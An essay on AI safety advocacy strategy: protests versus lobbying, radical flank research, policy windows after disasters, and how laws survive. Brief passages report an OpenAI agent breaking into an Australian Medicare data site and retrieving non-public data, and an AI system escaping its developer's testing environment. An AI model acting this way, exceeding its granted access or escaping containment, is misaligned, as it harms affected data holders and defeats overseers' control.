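Even so, Berglund and colleagues found that the protests had made new oil licences a more prominent issue and pushed politicians to take a position. They found no sign that Just Stop Oil had turned the public against Britain's climate targets. The group ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won its demand. Other groups wanted the same policy, so it is hard to say how much the protests contributed. But the demand was short, specific and something a government could grant, which probably helped it survive hostile coverage.

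### The dispute over an AI safety movement

In 2023, Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, argued for public campaigning. Hardly anyone was pressuring AI companies from outside at the time. She had worked in animal welfare, where companies are more willing to deal with negotiators when other activists are protesting. She expected protests to make AI companies more willing to admit outside evaluators too.

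Elmore wanted an indefinite global pause on developing the most advanced AI models. She thought "pause" was hard to misunderstand, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. In her view, the public only had to convey the purpose of a law, and others could work out the text. She most feared that a politician like Trump would adopt the slogan and his opponents would then reject it. But she thought AI would become a partisan issue even if safety advocates stayed quiet.

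In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, the head of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, argued for moving money and staff from research to advocacy. He estimated that American AI governance had more than three researchers for every advocate. He thought the main problem was that companies profit from releasing models early while other people bear much of the risk. In his view, researchers already understood this problem well enough, and changing it would take political work.

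He also rejected the idea that advocates could avoid opposition by waiting. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and at least one of them would notice a serious bill. He estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 might not change companies' behaviour until October 2027. Having to build a mass movement first could delay that until 2030.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, applies a similar argument to senior officials. Its author guesses that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. One more meeting would achieve little, because even the method the essay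 treats as most persuasive, a ten-minute doorstep conversation, shifts attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The author therefore wants several independent groups to repeat the same message.

Some of the essay's evidence is weaker than it looks. Only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI contained the word "takeover", but a reader who used an AI model to check them all found that 108, or 7 percent, raised loss of control or similar concerns. The author replied that fewer than 1 percent discussed human extinction or something comparable. The author also acknowledges that CeSIA does the kind of work the essay recommends funding.

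Green-Lowe and the CeSIA essay mainly support more lobbying, which can be quiet. Green-Lowe advised advocates to be polite, listen and find sponsors in both parties. A person could agree with all of this and still think a mass movement would be a mistake.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued against building a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He expected that most people would join because of jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, and that these grievances would take over the movement. He also thought that useful AI rules change too quickly for a movement to follow. For example, a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would already be demanding something unworkable. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to car design.

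Leicht also predicted a backlash. Opponents would blame careful organisations for what the most extreme protesters did, especially if the same donors funded both. Officials might also dismiss genuine public concern as manufactured by donors. He attributed the 99 to 1 vote to senators' belief that the opposition was real. He preferred groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated sexual images of children.

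Later events support his prediction about other grievances. In the November 2026 ballots, voters turned against data centres, and more of them worried about electricity bills than about harms from AI. But that anger did not depend on a safety movement, so avoiding one would not have kept the issue out of public debate. Safety advocates now have to decide whether to offer those voters a proposal or leave that to others.

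His fear of guilt by association also has some basis. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

However, policies won through quiet work with officials have been fragile too. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. When this happens, insiders without public support have little to threaten politicians with, much as Skocpol found with the American climate bill.

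### Proposals that serve aims governments already have

Advocates can also look for measures that an uninterested government would want anyway. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* gives three examples. A government that wants innovation could fund technology that reduces the danger, such as AI for developing vaccines. One that worries about national security could pay experts to track what new models can do. Any government has reason to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks on power or water supplies.

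Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, insists such proposals must genuinely serve the other aim. An official who discovers a hidden purpose is unlikely to trust the group again. This approach suits an early stage because it needs neither public attention nor a fight with the companies. It is much less useful for rules that companies strongly oppose, such as a power to block the release of a model.

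Quiet work with officials can also lead advocates to stop mentioning the risk that worries them. The CeSIA essay describes a joint submission by about ten organisations to an international consultation. Most of them had supported a call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk because the drafters feared that officials would dismiss the whole document. CeSIA declined to sign. The essay argues that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

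### Do radical protesters help moderate ones?

Elmore and Leicht disagree about whether protesters help or damage the organisations that negotiate. Researchers call this influence the *radical flank effect*. A radical group might make a moderate one look reasonable, or it might give the whole cause a bad name.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The experiments varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical goal, and whether it used peaceful or extreme tactics. In the climate experiment, the group with extreme tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

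Extreme tactics by the radical group raised support for the moderate group. The average rating rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The radical group itself lost support. A radical goal without extreme tactics had no clear effect on support for the moderate group.

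That last result suggests that a group could peacefully demand a ban on superintelligence without doing much harm to groups with milder demands, although it might be less popular itself. But participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues admit may have exaggerated the contrast. Also, nobody tried to convince participants that the groups were really the same, as a political opponent would.

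A British survey tested the idea on a real protest. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had the polling firm YouGov question 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The research later appeared in a journal as Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

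The survey had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time. The summit could explain the overall rise of 2.6 points, but it less easily explains why the rise was linked to awareness of Just Stop Oil. Greater awareness of the protesters was not linked to greater support for climate policies. If anything, the link was slightly negative, but it could easily have been due to chance.

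A larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit for moderates. It compared 8,001 French citizens' reactions to a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade and damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the protesters, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies.

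Other studies suggest less damage to the cause. Joly found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their view of the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes similar results from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* used German survey data and found that concern rose by about 1 percentage point after marches and 1.6 points after civil disobedience. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

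Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, offer a possible explanation for the disagreement between studies. Studies that find harm have mostly used invented groups, so they measure people's first reactions. Studies of real groups measure the reactions of people who have already heard about those groups many times and may have got used to them.

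One study covered 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. After short bursts of coverage of the radical group Last Generation, comments on left-leaning news sites became friendlier to the moderate group Fridays for Future, while those on right-leaning sites became more hostile to it. The benefit to moderates did not last.

### How far the climate evidence applies to AI

Before the M25 protest, 87 percent of people in the British survey had heard of Just Stop Oil, and many knew Friends of the Earth. Few people know any AI safety group, so for many, a disruptive protest would be their first contact with the cause. This makes the experiments with invented groups more relevant than the British survey. A moderate group can't benefit from the contrast with a radical one if nobody has heard of the moderate group.

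Opinions about AI are also less settled than opinions about climate change, so early impressions could matter more in either direction. The German split is a warning here, since neither American party had a clear advantage on AI in October 2026. A protest that made AI safety look like one party's cause could drive away sponsors whom advocates would need for years. None of these studies measured whether a law passed. They offer little evidence that every protest ruins a cause, and even less that disruption will win over people who are not already sympathetic.

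### Choosing by stage

| Stage | Quiet work is the better choice if | A public campaign is the better choice if |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Officials have no fixed position and the proposal helps them with something else | Officials refuse to discuss the risk, and a simple message has worked in small tests |
| Middle | A bill has sponsors and needs exact wording | Most people agree, but a few companies are blocking a bill that is ready |
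| Late | An agency is writing or enforcing detailed rules | Companies are using jobs or users to threaten politicians, and many people have felt the harm |

Each approach makes the other harder. A public campaign can lead officials to stop inviting insiders to meetings, and can bring more lobbyists into a dispute that had involved only a few specialists. It can also make legislators a target, as with the super PAC spending against Alex Bores. Quiet work can weaken a campaign when insiders praise a company that protesters are trying to pressure, or accept a compromise that drops the most popular demand. Using separate organisations with separate funding for the two approaches reduces some of this damage. Even Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two groups as clearly distinct.

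In late 2026, public support for rules on AI models was wide but shallow. That favours working quietly on the text of a bill while campaigning peacefully in public for one demand in it. The demand should be a principle that will outlast the current models, such as outside testing before release, and a regulator should set the technical thresholds. This partly answers Leicht's worry about outdated demands. Campaigners would still need to name a particular bill, so that politicians can't satisfy them with an unrelated one.

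### Signs that the approach is failing

Quiet work is failing when officials keep inviting a group to meetings but the drafts don't change. Before the first meeting, the group should write down which clause it wants and by what date. If two dates pass without progress, it should consider public pressure. It should also check whether it has stopped saying in public what it tells officials in private. If it has, it may be putting its access ahead of its purpose.

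A public campaign is in trouble when its supporters can say what they oppose but can't name the bill they want. Campaigners can count how many of fifty news articles about their protests mention the demand. If most are about the protesters, another protest of the same kind will probably get similar coverage. Campaigners should also poll each party's voters separately, because a rise in overall support can hide a loss in one party, which will matter when the bill needs votes from both.

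## Preparing for the event that opens a window, and keeping what is won

A campaign may wait years for a legislature to take up its demand. The wait often ends with an accident or a scandal, after which legislators want to act within weeks. That is too little time to write a good bill or win their trust.

### How a problem, a proposal and a political moment meet

The American political scientist John Kingdon explained these moments in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, a statistic, a crisis or a run of complaints convinces officials that something needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists circulate proposals for years, and the few that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists.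 In the politics stream, elections, new officials and shifts in the national mood change what can pass.

A policy window opens when a change in the problem or politics stream makes officials receptive. A *policy entrepreneur* is someone who spends years preparing a proposal, then presents it as the answer to the problem and pushes it through when a window opens. Windows close quickly. Officials may feel they have dealt with the matter, or they may fail once and not want to spend more time on it. A window can also close because nobody has a proposal ready.

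In Kingdon's account, the solution often exists before the problem that makes it popular, so campaigners can prepare without knowing which event will come. His account is less useful for prediction, because the three streams are much easier to identify after a law has passed.

### Which disasters change policy

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The last condition matters because it leaves an industry no time to prepare its own version of events.

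Congress's response to a disaster depended on more than the disaster's size. After earthquakes, a community of scientists and engineers used the hearings to argue for safer buildings and more research. Hurricanes had no comparable group for much of the period, so those hearings were mostly about relief money. After the Three Mile Island accident, supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already so divided that the same facts strengthened both sides.

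Oil spills show how an event can get a stalled bill passed. Congress had argued for more than a decade about liability for spills, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990 and left the state laws in place.

### How scandals change opinion

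In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee about *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), their book on scandals at large companies. Culpepper and Lee surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost ten years, including panels in six countries that questioned the same people several times. In the later rounds, some people read published news stories about a real scandal and others did not. Those who read the stories were fairly consistently more supportive of regulating companies, across countries and industries.

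Stories about particular victims mostly made little difference compared with a plain account of what a company did, although Lee had expected them to work better. This finding is useful to campaigners on AI, who often have no victim to present. However, the experiments measured opinions about regulation, not whether people would give money or attend a meeting.

Culpepper and Lee argue that a scandal gives many discontented people the same information at the same time and simplifies a technical subject. Politicians then face anger that ordinary polls had not measured. The effect depends on people drawing the same lesson. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Americans of both parties agreed that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed fraud. But left-leaning news outlets blamed weak regulation and right-leaning ones blamed his character, and their audiences tended to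 agree with them. Party loyalty can also block the effect. After reading that Exxon had known about global warming, British, French and German participants wanted more climate regulation. So did American Democrats, but Republicans' views hardly changed.

Lee concedes that the average effect of all scandals on policy might be small. This fits the study that Good Authority described, which found that public priorities did not predict significant policy changes. Lee's book is better evidence of how a scandal can lead to a law than of how often that happens.

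### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

After the 2008 financial crisis, everyone recognised the problem, and Congress had proposals for addressing it. The law professor Elizabeth Warren had suggested a regulator for consumer loans in 2007, and the House passed a broad financial reform bill in December 2009. In the Senate, Republicans were blocking debate on a similar bill.

Carl Levin, a Democratic senator, chaired an investigations subcommittee that could demand documents. By Culpepper's account, the investment bank Goldman Sachs handed over about two million emails in the belief that nobody would read them all, but Levin's staff went through them. They found employees using the phrase "shitty deal" for a package of mortgage debt that the bank sold to clients while reducing its own exposure to such debt. At a televised hearing in April 2010, Levin asked the bank's chief financial officer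 how he felt about the phrase, and the officer replied that it was unfortunate to have put it in an email.

Within days the Republicans stopped blocking the debate. They still disliked the bill, Culpepper says, but did not want to appear on television defending Goldman Sachs. The hearing was probably not the only cause, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued the bank for fraud eleven days earlier. In July President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created Warren's regulator and tightened limits on banks' trading with their own money.

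The Act left agencies to write almost 400 detailed rules. Five years later, the law firm Davis Polk counted more than a third of them as unfinished, and most voters had stopped following the subject. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest supervision until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Culpepper describes the newly exempt banks as small, but one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, had more than $200 billion in assets shortly before it failed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also the weaker rules and supervision that followed the 2018 law.

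Most of the Dodd-Frank Act survived. This fits the pattern Culpepper expects after a scandal, in which a strong reaction is followed by years of companies weakening the rules. Campaigners who plan only for the vote are therefore unprepared for the longer work of defending the rules afterwards.

### What to prepare, in order

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the essayist gabsherm argues that the proposals and relationships in place before a crisis almost entirely determine what the resulting law contains. That may be too strong, but it is a good reason to do the following work early.

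1. **Draft text.** A group needs a full bill and a version of two or three pages that a busy official will read. The US bank bailout of 2008 grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal. Congress rewrote much of it, but it negotiated over the Treasury's plan and not somebody else's. Text also helps when it is already moving. The European Parliament was considering a privacy law in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American and British agencies, and it used the anger to strengthen a law that lobbyists had been weakening. American officials finished their own draft much later, and it failed.
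2. **Sponsors.** Ideally they come from both parties and sit on the committee that would handle the bill. Their staff matter as much, because they do the drafting and legislators tend to consult them before outside experts.
3. **Evidence.** Campaigners can keep a file of smaller incidents, likely costs and answers to the main objections. They should also know which committee can demand company records, since the most damaging evidence may be out of their own reach. First reports of an accident are often wrong, so someone has to be ready to check them.
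4. **Allies.** Besides agreeing which clauses they will not trade, supporters need engineers or sympathetic firms who can testify that the rule is practical.
5. **A spokesperson.** This person has to explain in a sentence or two how the proposal would have prevented the event or limited the damage. After FTX, different outlets gave their audiences different causes, so it helps if both parties' voters will listen to the speaker.

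The bill's text comes first because sponsors will want to see it and allies need written clauses before they can agree on them. A small group may manage only the first two steps, but it should still update its draft every year, particularly on AI, where a definition can go out of date before an event makes the bill useful.

### The Solarium Commission and its 80 percent

gabsherm's best example is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to plan the defence of American computer networks. Four of its members were sitting legislators, from both chambers. In March 2020 it published more than 80 recommendations, and its staff turned many of them into draft bills. Nine months later, the public learned that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. A 2022 law that requires operators of critical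 infrastructure to report serious hacks drew heavily on the commission's work.

The dates make the SolarWinds hack look less decisive. Congress put about 25 of the commission's recommendations into its annual defence bill, and both chambers had passed that bill by 11 December 2020, two days before the hack became public. Because the bill passes every year, the commission did not need a crisis to get those recommendations through. The reporting law took another 15 months. In that time, criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline to stop carrying fuel and Russia invaded Ukraine, so SolarWinds was one of several events that led to the law.

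gabsherm also writes that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of the recommendations over five years. The figure appears to come from CSC 2.0, the commission's successor, which in 2024 counted about 48 percent as fully implemented and another 32 percent as nearly so. The 80 percent therefore includes unfinished work. In 2025 CSC 2.0 lowered the first figure to about 35 percent, partly because of cuts to the agencies involved. The cybersecurity agency also missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rules on reporting hacks.

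Even 35 percent is a good record for a commission. But Congress created this one and reserved seats on it for members of Congress. An outside group has to make up for lacking that advantage with years of meetings. gabsherm acknowledges that the proposals in all three of the essay's examples came from people inside government.

### What officials did after AI incidents in 2026

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard on 19 September. OpenAI said it had found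 no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

The breach does not fit Birkland's definition well, because the company knew about it at least four weeks before the government did. The breach still led to a taskforce and a rapid review. On 10 November the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations and promised an AI safety regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one recommendation was for a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

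But Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027 when the breach became public, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The incident seems to have made the plan stricter and more urgent. Parliament has not yet passed the laws, so the companies still have time to influence them.

American legislators also had draft text ready before an event. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in the House. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. A company that broke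 the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though not how people use them. Some safety groups liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Preemption that expires is less dangerous than the permanent preemption that tobacco companies won, but three years is a long time when the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles in months.

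On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and incident reporting. An AI system had escaped from its developer's testing environment that week, and Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the escape in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The incident gave the sponsors an argument for a bill they had already written, but criticism of the June draft probably did more to change the text. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, credited feedback on the draft and praised the bill's narrower preemption. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the bill was referred to two committees.

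Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, then held talks on AI legislation with the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The talks were largely prompted by a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, while cyber incidents were raising fears that developers could lose control of their models. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September there was almost no time left to pass a law before the midterms. The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

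In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and perhaps too many proposals, but not the political conditions to choose one. The election changed those conditions. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a plan for a new bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI (cited in Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January, so even the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again.

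### Europe's ban and Europe's delay

In June 2026 the European Union adopted a law that tightened some parts of its AI Act and postponed others. The law bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban followed an outcry over such images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The European Parliament was already considering a legislative proposal, so supporters of a ban could add it to that proposal.

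The same law postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI, which covers uses such as hiring and credit decisions. Rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. No accident prompted the delay, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025, saying it would help businesses. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow had also missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

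Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that left-wing and Green members of the European Parliament said the EU had given in to blackmail. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by contrast, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act excessive and thinks the EU bought time without fixing it.

New fears about AI did not stop the EU from postponing some of its AI rules. That spring Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model because it could be useful to hackers, and on 4 May thirty members of the European Parliament asked for stronger cybersecurity rules. Negotiators agreed to the delay three days later. The postponed rules mostly concern dangers other than hacking, though, and the EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models still began in August.

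| Change | Did an event lead to it? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australian AI safety law | Partly; the Medicare breach made an existing plan stricter | Promised for 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act in the US House | No; sponsors had drafted it before the July escape | Introduced, but not law |
| US Senate talks | Yes; a resignation and cyber incidents | Stalled before the election |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes | Yes; the Grok images | In force from 2 December |
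| EU delay of high-risk rules | No; missing standards and concern for business | Adopted |

Of the new limits on AI companies in the table, only the ban has taken effect. Its supporters had an easily understood harm to point to, a narrow demand, and a bill about to pass that they could amend. Campaigners with a broader demand can't copy the first two conditions, but they can keep a list of bills likely to pass in the next year and have an amendment ready for each.

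### How gains are lost

Once public attention falls, as Downs described, companies can usually weaken a law without getting it repealed. They can lobby the agency that writes the details, ask for exemptions or wait for the agency's budget to shrink. Legislators may also find it easier to postpone a rule than to abolish it, as with Europe's missing standards. Campaigners for a law that depends on later technical work should therefore ask who will do the work, who will pay for it and what rule applies if it is late.

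California shows how quickly companies can respond to a new law. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered signatures for a ballot measure on privacy. Legislators passed their own version in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, partly because they could later amend a law they had passed themselves. Companies immediately began trying to weaken the law. In 2020 Mactaggart put a second measure on the ballot, one that legislators may strengthen but not weaken, and about 56 percent of voters approved it. According to Culpepper, technology companies then tried to keep California's law from becoming the national standard by promoting milder laws in other states, starting with a Virginia bill that Amazon had written.

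### What protects a law

Secure funding helps protect an agency because opponents often find it easier to cut its budget than to abolish it. The Dodd-Frank Act let Warren's regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, draw money from the Federal Reserve, so it did not depend on Congress's annual budget. This worked for more than a decade. But in 2025 Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half, and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

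A right to sue lets people enforce a law when officials have lost interest. Illinois passed a law on fingerprints and face scans in 2008, after a fingerprint payment company went bankrupt and people worried about what would happen to its data. The law lets individuals sue. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce. Illinois residents were suing Facebook by 2015, while Texas brought its first case in 2022. Texas eventually won $1.4 billion from Facebook's owner, compared with $650 million in Illinois, so public enforcement can be powerful once it starts. When individuals can sue, lawyers may also pursue technical violations that hurt nobody. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft bill from October 2026 that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

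Reporting requirements can renew public attention at regular intervals. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American factories to publish data on the toxic chemicals they release. This gave journalists a new story each year, and reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade, though some of the fall came from changes in how firms measured them. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. These reports will help campaigners most if the public can read them.

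A law also lasts longer if organised groups gain from it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared what happened to American reforms after they passed. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes, but the taxpayers who benefited were not organised, and Congress gradually opened new loopholes. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the old regulator and new airlines built their businesses around the new rules. Beneficiaries can still lose, as the repeal of American clean energy credits shows. Mandatory AI audits would create auditing firms with a reason to defend the requirement. Those firms might prefer a complicated audit to an effective one, so campaigners should not leave the design to them.

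### Whether laws made after scandals are badly designed

The law professor Roberta Romano made the best-known case against laws passed in response to a crisis in a 2005 article on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She argued that much of the existing research gave little support to the act's corporate governance rules. In her account, policy entrepreneurs had recycled old proposals, and legislators had no time to ask whether these would have prevented the frauds. Her criticism applies to the advice to keep a bill ready, because being ready gives an advantage to whoever prepared, whether or not their idea suits the problem. Similarly, surveillance proposals that officials had wanted for years became law within weeks of the attacks of September 2001.

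John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in a 2012 article on the Dodd-Frank Act that investors are more scattered than banks and harder to organise. In normal times the banks win, so reformers who wait for a calm debate may never get a law. Romano wanted crisis laws to expire unless Congress renewed them. Coffee objected that the renewal vote would come when the public had stopped watching and the industry had recovered its influence.

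Coffee is probably right about when strong laws can pass, but a law passed in haste may still be a bad one. Campaigners can reduce this risk by publishing their draft before any event, so that critics have time to find its mistakes, as they did with the June draft in Congress. After an event, campaigners should ask whether their proposal would have made a difference. Under a duty to report incidents within days, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach weeks earlier, but a limit on the size of new models might not have prevented it.

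Romano's expiry dates make sense for the parts of a law that rest on guesses. Legislators could make the duty to report permanent and require a new decision every three years on who has to report. If a company with less than $500 million in revenue built a dangerous model, legislators could correct the threshold without reopening the whole law.
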